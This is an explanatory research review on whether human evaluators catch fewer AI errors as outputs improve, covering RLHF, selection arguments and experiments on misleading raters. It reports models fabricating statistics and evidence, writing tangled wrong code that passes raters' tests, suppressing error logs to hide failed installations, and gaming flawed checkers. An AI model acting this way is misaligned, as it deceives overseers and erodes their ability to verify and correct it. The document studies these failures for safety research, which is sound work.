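# Evidence that human evaluators become less accurate as AI outputs grow more sophisticated

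## What it means for an evaluator to become less accurate

An evaluator is a person who judges whether an AI system's output is good. AI companies rely on paid raters to compare chatbot answers, and developers train the next version of the model on those comparisons. Companies also rely on testers to grade answers before a release. Programmers who read AI-written code before merging it are evaluators too, as are ordinary users deciding whether to believe what a chatbot has told them. An AI system that does the same job is an AI judge.

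As AI systems improve, their remaining mistakes may become harder to see. Evaluators would then miss a growing share of them, and anything that depends on their verdicts, such as training, testing and everyday trust, would suffer. Researchers have looked for this effect in training experiments, comparisons of weaker and stronger models, and errors that reviewers have missed in practice. Their results need careful reading because "less accurate" has several meanings, and an evaluator can get worse in one sense while improving in another.

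### Scoring an evaluator

Measuring an evaluator's accuracy requires gold labels, the verdicts that a study treats as true. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports that people accepted more of a model's wrong answers after the model was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For reading questions, the gold labels came from three to five people who had read the passage with no time limit. For programming problems, a program counted as correct only if it passed all the automatic tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

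Given a gold label, an evaluator can go wrong in two ways. Accepting a wrong output is a false positive, and rejecting a right one is a false negative. (In safety work a "positive" is often a violation that somebody has found, so the words swap places and a missed violation is a false negative.) The measures follow:

- The false positive rate, $f$, is the share of wrong outputs that the evaluator accepts.
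- The error detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that the evaluator rejects, $1 - f$.
- The false negative rate is the share of right outputs that the evaluator rejects, $1 - a$, where $a$ is the share of right outputs accepted.
- Overall accuracy is the share of all outputs on which the verdict matches the gold label.

If a fraction $p$ of the outputs are right, then

$$\text{overall accuracy} = p \cdot a + (1 - p)(1 - f).$$

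The error detection rate has weight $1 - p$ in this sum, the share of outputs that are wrong. As the model improves, the evaluator's ability to catch mistakes therefore has less effect on overall accuracy.

Suppose an evaluator checks 1,000 answers from Model A, which is right 60% of the time, and 1,000 from Model B, which is right 95% of the time. She accepts 90% of each model's right answers, 30% of Model A's wrong answers, and 60% of Model B's wrong answers.

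| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 540 of 600 | 855 of 950 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 120 of 400 | 30 of 50 |
| Overall accuracy | 82% | 87.5% |
| Error detection rate | 70% | 40% |

Her overall accuracy has improved, and the number of errors she misses has fallen by three quarters. But she caught 70% of Model A's errors and only 40% of Model B's. Her accuracy rose only because Model B makes fewer errors. If she had still caught 70% of them, her accuracy would have reached 89%, and she would have missed 15 errors instead of 30.

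If she had accepted every Model B answer without reading it, she would have scored 95%, higher than the 87.5% she scored by evaluating them. Of the 115 Model B answers she rejected, 95 were right. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) make the same point about accepting everything in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, noting that if a model is right 90% of the time, a rater who accepts every answer scores 90%.

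### Which figure matters for which purpose

Someone who acts on the accepted answers should care how many of them are wrong. That is 120 out of 660 for Model A (18%) and 30 out of 885 for Model B (3.4%), so this person is better off with Model B, however badly the evaluator is doing. The comparison assumes that the two models' errors are equally harmful and that people ask both models the same number of questions. If people ask Model B five times as many questions, the evaluator accepts 150 wrong answers from it, compared with 120 from Model A.

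Anyone who relies on the evaluator as a safeguard needs to know the error detection rate, because it measures what the check adds to the model's own reliability. A hospital worried about rare, serious mistakes would find little reassurance in 87.5% if the evaluator misses most of them. The error detection rate also matters for training, because training reinforces whatever outputs evaluators accept.

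Comparing two models calls for something else again. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, start from the pass rate that an imperfect evaluator or AI judge will report. If the true pass rate is $x$, the reported one is

$$y = a x + f(1 - x),$$

so a true difference of $\Delta x$ between two models shows up as $(a - f)\,\Delta x$. The factor $a - f$ is Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing that equals 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one who guesses. Balanced accuracy carries the same information on a more familiar scale. It is the average of $a$ and $1 - f$, and it does not depend on how many of the outputs happen to be right. In the example J falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and balanced accuracy from 80% to 65%, which is closer to what most people would mean by "she got worse".

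In one real case from Collot and colleagues, 83 of 1,000 outputs were violations. One candidate judge missed 20 of them and the other missed 36, but the second was more accurate overall (90% against 85%) because it raised fewer false alarms on the harmless outputs (69 against 133). Collot and colleagues call the first judge better. That seems right if the aim is to compare models, though a team that has to deal with every false alarm might reasonably disagree.

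Their derivation assumes that $a$ and $f$ are the same for both models, but the worry about sophisticated outputs is that $f$ changes. Suppose Model A is still right 60% of the time but its wrong answers become more convincing, so the evaluator accepts 60% of them instead of 30%. Her approval rate rises from 66% to 78%, which looks like progress even though the model is no more accurate.

Overall accuracy is still a fair way to compare two evaluators on the same set of outputs, provided right and wrong outputs are roughly balanced. It also works when evaluators pick the better of two answers, since, as Collot and colleagues note, the labels are then balanced by construction. Agreement between evaluators is a poorer measure, because two people fooled by the same answer still agree.

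### How ratings become training

Preference training trains a model to produce outputs that people prefer, or that a model of their ratings scores highly. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which was used to train the first ChatGPT. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a standard recipe that goes back to OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT model and begins with a language model that can already follow instructions.

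Next, raters see a prompt with two or more answers and mark which they prefer. They may use a graded scale, but developers usually reduce the result to a choice of one answer over another. InstructGPT used about 33,000 prompts at this stage.

The developers then train a reward model, a second language model whose output is a single number, to predict those choices. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of a rater preferring answer 1 to answer 2 depends only on the gap between their scores:

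$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}.$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. An answer that leads by one point has about a 73% chance, and one that leads by two points has about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The formula doesn't include whether an answer is correct, so a rater who was fooled by a wrong answer supplies the same kind of data as one who noticed the error.

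Last comes policy optimisation. The policy is the model in training. It answers new prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards answers that score well. In symbols, the algorithm looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right),$$

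where $r(x, y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The second term, the KL penalty, measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from those of the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, gives the reason for the penalty: a policy that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors.

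Preference training has many variants. Direct preference optimisation trains the policy on the pairs of answers without a reward model, and many developers now use AI judges for some or all of the ratings. Preference training is also only one stage in making a current model. Another is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program rather than a rater checks the answer to, say, a mathematics problem. Lambert describes preference training as largely about style and qualities that are hard to write down, with verifiable rewards contributing more in mathematics and code. An experiment on preference training is therefore relevant to only part of what shapes today's systems, and perhaps a smaller part than in 2023.

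### What is true, what raters approve, what the reward model scores

Wen and colleagues separate three quantities that training on human feedback tends to blur: whether an output is correct, whether a human evaluator with limited time approves of it, and what score the training proxy assigns to it. Developers want correctness, usually measure approval, and optimise the score. Things can therefore go wrong in two places, when the score diverges from approval and when approval diverges from correctness.

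Researchers have studied the gap between score and approval extensively under the name over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) is the standard reference. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), that experiment tracked a "gold" reward as training moved the policy away from its starting point, and found that it rose roughly with the square root of the KL distance and then declined. This is a case of Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. However, the gold reward was a fixed reward model standing in for human annotators. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) also uses a stand-in, though a much larger model. These curves show a policy losing simulated approval, but they include no ground-truth labels and don't show whether a real person would notice an error.

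For evaluator accuracy, the gap that matters is between approval and truth. Some of this gap is harmless and built into the data. Lambert points out that the answer a rater chooses is often incorrect and only better than the alternative, which may also be wrong. Some of the gap comes from raters' preferences. According to *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators sometimes rewarded fluency, length and apparent completeness, which help errors go unnoticed. If a reward model learns these preferences, the policy can raise its score by producing outputs with those qualities. Wen and colleagues observe that people can still recognize and discard bad output if only the reward model rates it highly. Nothing in the ordinary process stops bad output that people also mistake for good.

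### Sophistication, task difficulty and capability

The sophistication of an answer is different from the difficulty of the task. An evaluator might check two wrong answers to the same question about a tax return. One adds two figures incorrectly on the first line. The other applies an exemption that no longer exists, inside a calm and orderly explanation. The second error is harder to notice, and in that sense the second answer is more sophisticated. A question about a company that trades in three countries is a more difficult task, because the evaluator would struggle to settle it whatever answer she saw.

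Capability is a property of the system that wrote the answer, and the capability gap is the difference in ability between that system and its evaluator. In practice, both tend to rise along with question difficulty, because people give harder questions to more capable models. A more capable model also gets the easy questions right, so its remaining mistakes are mostly on hard ones, and an evaluator may catch fewer of them even if its answers are no more persuasive than before. Some studies try to separate the effect of question difficulty from that of persuasiveness. Wen and colleagues compute the false positive rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, and Zhu and colleagues account for how hard an answer is to check without its explanation.

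The evaluator's standards have to stay fixed too. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) is about people whose standards rise as better models appear. To them, an unchanged system seems to get worse, and their labels from different years reflect different standards. The paper uses votes on pairs of unchanged models, collected on Arena, a public site where people compare anonymous answers. Any change in the votes on a pair has to come from the voters, their prompts or the site.

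### Three claims that people run together

The basic claim is that evaluators catch a smaller share of errors as AI systems advance. This differs from saying that evaluators catch fewer errors in more sophisticated outputs, which is close to true by definition. The empirical questions are whether progress in AI produces such outputs and, if so, how much the error detection rate falls.

A further claim is that preference training causes the error detection rate to fall. Testing this requires comparing the same model before and after training, on the same questions, and ideally a third version trained on correctness instead of approval. The rate could also fall for reasons unrelated to preference training, such as greater capability or harder tasks. And preference training could lower the rate in an experiment but have little effect on a finished product. A before-and-after training result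 is weak evidence that smarter models are harder to check, though people often cite it for that claim.

Evaluators' accuracy might decline gradually as the capability gap widens, or it might stay high until some point and then drop quickly. A sudden drop might come without the warning that a gradual decline would give. Comparing accuracy on only two models cannot distinguish these patterns, because either one could produce the same two results.

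### The missing answer key

Researchers need gold labels to count the wrong outputs and calculate any of these rates, so they tend to study mathematics, multiple-choice questions and code that comes with tests. The most worrying tasks are of another kind. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on what is correct, from fuzzy ones, where the criteria are unclear. Fuzziness alone is not a problem, because people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus without being able to define one. The problem is fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what a large set of safety experiments implies about how a future AI system will behave. The paper argues that human approval does not indicate correctness on those tasks,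 and without gold labels, researchers cannot calculate an error detection rate for them either.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest two stand-ins. Researchers can give laypeople tasks that only experts find easy to check and treat the experts' verdicts as gold labels, or they can use finished research problems whose answers became known only after the AI system's training data ends. Both are sensible, but someone must still judge how far the results carry over to tasks with no answer key. Expert gold labels also bias the measured error detection rate upward, because when an error fools the experts, they label it correct, and an evaluator who accepts it gets credit.

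## Theoretical reasons to expect a decline, and reasons to doubt it

The main reason to expect a decline is that training on human approval selects for the errors people miss. The argument has four premises:

- Evaluators catch some kinds of error more often than others.
- Training makes the outputs that evaluators accept more common, and those they reject less common.
- The model can produce the kinds of error that evaluators tend to miss, and can do so repeatedly.
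- Training does not remove those errors as fast as it removes the rest.

If all four hold, most of the errors left after training will be ones that evaluators miss, and the error detection rate will fall. This can happen even if the evaluators remain as skilled as before and the model has no intention to deceive. Similarly, when farmers weed by hand, the weeds that look like the crop survive, and over many generations the weeds come to resemble it.

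### A worked example

Suppose 80% of a model's errors are visible ones, which evaluators catch 90% of the time, and 20% are hidden ones, which they catch 20% of the time. The error detection rate is

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 76\%.$$

Suppose training discards the rejected outputs, and the next model makes visible and hidden errors in the same proportion as the outputs that remain. Of every 100 errors, evaluators miss 8 visible and 16 hidden ones, so two thirds of the new model's errors are hidden and the detection rate is 43%. Another round lowers it to 24%. It can't fall below 20% unless the model starts making errors that are even harder to notice.

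The example also assumes that the model gives no more right answers than before. This is pessimistic, because most of the answers evaluators reject are wrong. The assumption doesn't affect the detection rate, which depends only on the mix of errors, but it greatly affects how many errors get through. The table shows 1,000 outputs from a model that starts out 60% right, with evaluators who accept 90% of right answers.

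| | Before | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of errors that are hidden | 20% | 67% | 94% |
| Error detection rate | 76% | 43% | 24% |
| Errors missed if correctness stays at 60% | 96 | 227 | 304 |
| Errors missed if selection also raises correctness | 96 | 86 | 76 |

In the last row, the model's correctness rises to 85% and then 90%. Each time, the evaluators miss fewer errors but catch a smaller share of them. In the row above, the model can't solve the problems it gets wrong and can only change how its wrong answers look.

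Real training adjusts probabilities instead of discarding outputs, but the algebra is similar. Under the objective with a KL penalty from the previous section, the ideal policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use this to work out when a bad trait spreads. If a fraction $h$ of the starting model's answers to a prompt have the trait, training changes that fraction by

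$$\frac{h(1-h)(m_1 - m_0)}{Z},$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over answers with the trait, $m_0$ is the average over the others, and $Z$ is the average over all of them. Their main concern is sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's false belief, but the formula holds for any trait, including a hidden error.

Hidden errors therefore grow as a share of all outputs only when evaluators approve them more often than the average output, correct answers included. In the last row of the table, their share rises from 8% to 10% and then falls to 9.5%. Evaluators approve 80% of them, which is above the overall approval rate at first (64%) but below it after one round (85%). The factor $h(1-h)$ is also close to zero when the model almost never makes the error, so training has little to amplify.

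### Random slips and blind spots

An evaluator's random mistakes give the model nothing to exploit, because they don't favor any kind of wrong answer over another. The clearest evidence that this matters comes from automatic checkers. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using checkers with deliberate faults. Moderate random errors slowed learning but had little effect on final accuracy. A checker that also accepted near misses soon accepted almost every wrong answer the models gave, and the models stopped improving.

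In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) got the worst result from a checker that accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. The model had learned to write something resembling code and then make up the code's output. Egashira and colleagues found that such a collapse can happen even when the checker accepts very few wrong answers at the start, so an error rate measured before training poorly predicts the effect of training.

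Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of automatic checkers and also concluded that the harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the model can find and reproduce the error. This explains some of the more optimistic results. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), for instance, models random errors and finds that learning can succeed as long as Youden's J is above zero. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that models tolerate a fair amount of noise, but its controlled experiments leave out persistent blind spots.

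People probably make both kinds of mistake. A tired rater who clicks the wrong button adds noise, while a shared preference for fluent, complete-looking answers is a blind spot.

### When raters see only part of what happened

Sometimes a rater misses an error because nothing she sees would reveal it. For example, an AI agent might run hundreds of commands and then show its user a short log. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models RLHF with a rater who sees only the log, forms a belief about what happened, and tends to prefer the log that suggests the better outcome. Given unlimited comparisons, RLHF then favours the policy with the highest apparent value, $J_{\text{obs}}$, whatever its true value, $J$.

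A run's overestimation error is the amount by which it looks better than it was, and its underestimation error is the amount by which it looks worse. Averaged over all of a policy's runs, these are $E^+$ and $E^-$, and

$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = E^+ - E^-.$$

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparison with the policy that is truly best:

- **Deceptive inflation** is a higher apparent value together with a higher $E^+$. The policy looks better partly because the rater overestimates it more.
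- **Overjustification** is a lower true value together with a lower $E^-$. The policy gives up something useful in order to show the rater how well it is doing.

They prove that RLHF leads to at least one of these failures if the same events always produce the same log, the truly best policy does not maximize $J_{\text{obs}}$, and the policy RLHF chooses does not maximize $J$. This follows from the equation, because switching from the truly best policy to the one RLHF chooses raises $J_{\text{obs}}$ and lowers $J$. $E^+ - E^-$ must therefore grow, which requires more overestimation, less underestimation, or both.

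In their main example, an agent has installed some graphics drivers and can go on to install CUDA, a software toolkit. A failed installation costs 5 points if the error appears in the log. The agent can also suppress error messages. A hidden failure costs $5 + r$, because the rater dislikes concealment, but it leaves the same log as stopping after the drivers, which costs nothing. If the rater thinks there is a probability $q$ that this log conceals a failure, she values it at $-q(5 + r)$. When trying the installation openly is truly the best policy, RLHF will still choose concealment if

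$$q < \frac{5}{5 + r}.$$

With $r = 1$, openness is the better strategy only if the rater is more than 83% sure that silence means a hidden failure. Simulations with an artificial rater matched the predicted threshold.

Making raters more suspicious doesn't always help. If the installation will probably fail, the agent should stop after installing the drivers, but a very suspicious rater takes the short log as a sign of a cover-up. RLHF then favours an agent that attempts the installation anyway and shows the errors, a behaviour called overjustification. In another example, success leaves no trace in the log, so the agent turns on long, unwanted logging to convince a distrustful rater that it did the work.

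When answers are either right or wrong and the rater is sure of her verdicts, $E^+$ is the share of all outputs that are wrong and accepted, which is $(1-p)f$ in the notation of the previous section. $E^-$ is the share that are right and rejected, $p(1-a)$. If training raises approval without raising correctness, the false positive rate must rise, the false negative rate must fall, or both. A fall in false negatives alone would be an improvement, so experiments need to measure the two rates separately.

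The theorem doesn't estimate how large either failure will be, and it applies when raters lack information, not when they lack time or expertise. The problem would disappear if the rater knew exactly how the policy behaved and reasoned perfectly, because she would then know how often silence means failure. Lang and colleagues call that case unrealistic. Still, raters who learn how a model tends to behave could recover some of the lost accuracy, which the worked example above doesn't account for.

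### Being right also earns approval

Evaluators normally accept right answers more often than hidden errors, so training a model to win their approval pushes it towards correctness as well. Correctness may also be easier to learn, because the same skills earn approval from many evaluators on many questions, while a convincing error has to be tailored to the question and may not fool a more careful evaluator.

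Some results with automatic checkers support this. One of the faulty checkers that Gupta and Joshi describe responded to its trigger word only half the time, and the model never learned to exploit it. In another study, incomplete software tests accepted some wrong programs throughout training, but their share did not grow over 800 steps and accuracy on new problems did not suffer. When models could tamper with the checker, they learned to cheat most readily when they rarely succeeded honestly. The selection argument is therefore most plausible for tasks that the model can't yet do properly.

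How hard training pushes also matters. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a toy case with three possible answers:

| Answer | True quality | Reward score | Starting probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.9 | 0.62 | 49% |
| Middling | 0.6 | 0.48 | 49% |
| Bad | 0.4 | 0.64 | 2% |

Moderate training helps even though the bad answer has the highest score. With $\beta = 0.05$, average quality rises from 0.74 to 0.86, because most of the probability moves from the middling answer to the good one. The bad answer's probability rises only from 2% to about 5%, and it exceeds the good answer's only if $\beta$ falls below about 0.006. A model can therefore improve on average while its worst answers, which are also the most convincing, become more common.

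Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, go further and argue that some reward errors help training by keeping the policy from settling on mediocre answers. This suggests that outputs could improve even if evaluators detect a smaller share of errors.

### Is checking easier than producing?

A broader reason for optimism is that judging work usually takes less skill and effort than doing it. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, made this case in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). Many mathematical puzzles are hard to solve but easy to check. People can also tell who is winning a match without being good enough to play in it, or compare phones without knowing how to build one.

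Leike's most relevant example is academic review. A paper for NeurIPS, a large AI conference, takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and 12 hours to review, yet separate committees agree on whether to accept it 77% of the time. This agreement is weaker evidence of accurate reviewing than it seems, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time. Agreement also doesn't show that either committee was right.

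In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth rejects the claim that checking a solution is generally easier than producing one. Anyone can write a computer program that eventually stops, but no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will stop. The mathematical puzzles in Leike's argument belong to a class called NP, which by definition contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so they don't show that checking is easier in general.

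One objection in the discussion below Wentworth's post is that evaluators can demand a proof with the answer and send back anything they can't follow. Another is that a security flaw is easy to confirm once somebody has pointed it out. Both are good reasons to expect assistance to help. But evaluators send work back only if they notice that they haven't understood it, and confirming one flaw doesn't rule out others.

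In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth applies the selection argument to shopping, with customers in place of raters. He expects most of the things in his house to have flaws that he never noticed and would have paid to avoid. Since these flaws didn't affect what he bought, the manufacturers had no reason to fix them. Commenters were less pessimistic, and one said that research into popular products mostly turns up good qualities they hadn't known about.

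The two men disagree less than their main claims suggest. Leike accepts that deliberately deceptive work may be much harder to check, that reviewing code without running it could be harder than rewriting it, and that models will at some point learn to fool their evaluators. His claim is also about assisted evaluators checking a system of similar ability. Checking could still take far less effort than producing while evaluators missed a growing share of errors, because the selection argument requires only that evaluators catch some errors more reliably than others.

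### Predictions that experiments could test

A falling error detection rate would not settle the argument, because training could also lower the rate by removing the obvious errors and leaving the rest. A better measure is the number of wrong answers that evaluators accept before and after training. If the model is learning to exploit evaluators' blind spots, that number should rise on problems it can't solve. If it is mainly learning to answer correctly, the number should fall.

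Researchers could also group errors by how often evaluators caught each kind before training. Selection alone would increase the share of errors that evaluators often miss, but leave the detection rate within each kind unchanged. A drop within a kind would suggest that the model had learned to disguise those errors better, or that the remaining questions were harder. The natural test for the problem that Lang and colleagues describe is to show raters the full record during training, which should remove the advantage of hiding failures.

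The dispute over checking is harder to test. A commenter on Wentworth's post suggested looking for flaws that take one hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to notice, in fields where the truth eventually becomes known. If Leike is right, such searches will usually take much less effort than doing the work, at least when nobody has tried to hide the flaws. If Wentworth is right, long investigations will keep finding important problems that ordinary checks missed. Wentworth agrees that his view is testable but expects the tests to take a lot of work, since they would require close study of many different things.

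## Human raters before and after preference training

Wen and colleagues presented the best-known test of these predictions at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2025. They asked people to judge outputs from the same model before and after preference training, without telling them which version had written each output. The evaluators accepted far more of the trained version's wrong outputs than of the earlier version's. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that faults in the training may explain much of this result.

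### Two tasks and three rewards

The reading task used multiple-choice questions from QuALITY about passages of about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,750 English words). Wen and colleagues kept only two of the four options for each question, the correct answer and the most popular wrong one. The model had to choose one and write an argument for it. For the programming task, the model had to write Python programs to solve algorithmic puzzles from APPS.

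Both models were small even for 2024, with about 7 billion parameters each. The reading model was a version of Llama 2 that had learned from 531 examples of answers with arguments. The programming model was a version of DeepSeek-Coder that had learned from 2,148 correct solutions. Wen and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning with three different rewards:

- **Task-specific reward, for reading.** A reward model learned from 8,525 human verdicts on answers and arguments, which came from an earlier experiment without time limits.
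- **General reward, for reading.** A reward model learned from 38,716 comparisons of chatbot answers by visitors to Arena.
- **Programming reward.** A program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest of the puzzle's tests.

The programming reward was meant to imitate human evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. It used no human ratings because too few existed to train a reward model. The reward's correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, fairly close to the 0.63 correlation between two people's verdicts.

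Wen and colleagues started with 45 evaluators for the reading task and 20 for the programming task. They dropped those who did badly in a practice round, including some who agreed with whatever the model argued. This left 35 native English speakers from the freelance site Upwork for reading, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering for programming. The remaining evaluators were therefore probably more careful than the average user.

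Readers could consult the passage and had three minutes per question. Programmers had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. Everyone chose one of five confidence levels, from 0% to 100%. Only a level above 50% counted as accepting the output, so "unsure" counted as a rejection.

Reading evaluators earned \$3 for a correct verdict and \$1.50 for an incorrect one. The programmers' pay depended on confidence too:

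| Programmer's verdict | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| 100% confident | \$9 | \$1 |
| 75% confident | \$4 | \$2 |
| Unsure | \$2 | \$2 |

Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage raters from answering "unsure", so they never paid less for a hesitant guess than for that answer. They warn against reading the confidence levels as true probabilities.

### What the evaluators accepted

Each task used 250 questions. The two versions of the model were both right or both wrong, in balanced numbers, on 200 of them, and only one version was right on the other 50. Wen and colleagues reweighted the verdicts to estimate approval and error rates for a typical mix of questions.

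| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| False positive rate after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| Evaluators' error rate before training | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Evaluators' error rate after training | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Change in approval (percentage points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |

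The increases of 24.1% and 18.3% in the false positive rate given in the abstract are percentage points. In relative terms, the rate rose by half or more in every case. Evaluators caught 59% of the reading model's errors before training with the task-specific reward and 35% afterwards. For programs, they caught 70% of errors before training and 52% afterwards.

Judging by the sampling, each false positive rate is based on about 100 questions, all of which both versions got wrong. If each output received one verdict, chance alone could move the measured differences by about 13 points in either direction. The rises are too large to be noise, but their exact size is uncertain. The error rate rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming. The programming result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049), as one might expect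 with ten evaluators.

A higher error rate could also come from evaluators rejecting more right outputs. The published figures allow a rough check. By the previous section's equation, approval minus correctness is the share of outputs wrong but accepted minus the share right but rejected, and the error rate is the sum of the two. Wen and colleagues report that correctness barely changed, and if it did not change at all, the two shares moved as follows:

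| Change in share of all outputs (percentage points) | Wrong but accepted | Right but rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +10.8 | +4.8 |
| Reading, general reward | +8.4 | −1.0 |
| Programming | +14.4 | 0 |

In programming, essentially all the extra mistakes came from accepting wrong programs. With the task-specific reward, evaluators also rejected more right answers, so they hadn't just become more trusting. Their error rate was 58.5%, worse than random guessing.

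Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, since evaluators spent at least as long on the trained versions' outputs. They were also more confident in their mistakes after the models were trained. More of the readers who accepted a wrong answer did so with 100% confidence. Among programmers who accepted one, the shift was mostly to 75% confidence, perhaps because they knew the puzzles were hard.

### How the wrong outputs got through

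Evaluators explained their verdicts in writing, so Wen and colleagues could see what had convinced them. Both versions of the reading model made up evidence, but the untrained version's inventions were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. Asked about the effect of redirecting money to open-access journals, both versions wrongly answered that publishers' funds would grow. The untrained version gave loose reasoning, while the trained version invented statistics about gains to the British and American economies, which one evaluator cited as a reason to agree. Even real figures on national economic gains would not have shown that publishers benefited.

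The trained version also quoted real lines from the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, so an evaluator who looked up the quotation would find it. Its arguments were also more consistent. The untrained version sometimes argued for one option and then chose the other, which made the error easier to notice.

In programming, the trained version's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests an evaluator wrote, while the untrained version's wrong programs typically failed the first test. In one case, the evaluator accepted the trained version's program, which passed only 26.8% of the official tests, but found the error in the untrained version's program, which passed 58.3% and was neatly divided into parts. Wrong programs from the trained version tended to have fewer functions and more tangled branching, which made them harder to follow. They also contained fewer of the mistakes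 that evaluators look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

Much of the programming result follows directly from the reward. Training favoured programs that passed two easy tests, and evaluators also checked programs with a few easy tests, so the remaining errors were ones that easy tests miss, like the hidden errors in the previous section's worked example. This can happen even if the model has no skill at persuasion. But selection for easy tests doesn't explain the tangled code, since tidy programs can pass them just as well.

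Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs from the model's internal activity. Their detector resembled one that works almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on their own model. This result may be weak evidence about concealment, because a model that can't distinguish its wrong programs from its correct ones would have nothing to conceal.

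### Rewarding correctness instead

To test whether the imperfect rewards were the cause, Wen and colleagues ran a control in which they rewarded the reading model only for choosing the right answer and the programming model only for passing every test. They then repeated the human evaluation on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness improved. The false positive rate rose much less than under the imperfect rewards, and approval rose slightly or fell.

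The programming half of this control is more informative than the reading half. Evaluators became more confident in their verdicts, and their confidence was better calibrated. In the reading half, the model got no reward for its arguments, so they were generally unconvincing and led evaluators to choose "unsure". An "unsure" answer counts as a rejection, so a poor argument keeps the false positive rate low without helping evaluators find the error.

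Rewarding only correctness can also make outputs harder to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe an experiment at OpenAI in which a model from the GPT-4 family was trained on primary-school mathematics problems and rewarded only for correct final answers. The model became much more accurate, but it began to solve each problem several times, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. Before this training, contractors given 45 seconds per solution could reliably tell right from wrong. Afterwards they were slower and less accurate, especially on problems the model couldn't reliably solve.

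These evaluators were probably confused more than persuaded, and 45 seconds is very little time to judge a long, rambling solution. But their accuracy fell even though the model was not trained to win approval. The control in Wen and colleagues' experiment therefore supports only the narrow conclusion that imperfect rewards caused most of the drop in accuracy in that set-up. It doesn't follow that evaluation would stay easy if developers could reward correctness directly.

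### The missing stories

Chandna and colleagues had planned to build on the experiment. When they reran the reading task with the general reward, the reward again rose while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models almost always chose the same letter, A or B, whatever the question. The original, publicly available starting model already chose B 88.5% of the time.

They traced this to the code, which cut each passage to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o both versions of each passage and asked whether the short one still contained enough information to settle the question. GPT-4o judged 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions unanswerable from the short version. It is not a perfect judge, but it answered more than 90% of the questions correctly when it had the full text.

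The reward model received the question, the two options and the policy's argument, but not the passage, so it couldn't distinguish real quotations from invented ones. Since the policy usually couldn't determine the answer and the reward model couldn't check it, training could do little to raise the policy's reward except make its arguments more persuasive.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with three changes. They gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model. They replaced Llama 2, which can't take in such long texts, with the newer Llama 3.1. They also had the model reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. The reward and the accuracy increased together, and the reward hacking had disappeared. (Reward hacking means raising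 the score without doing the task better.)

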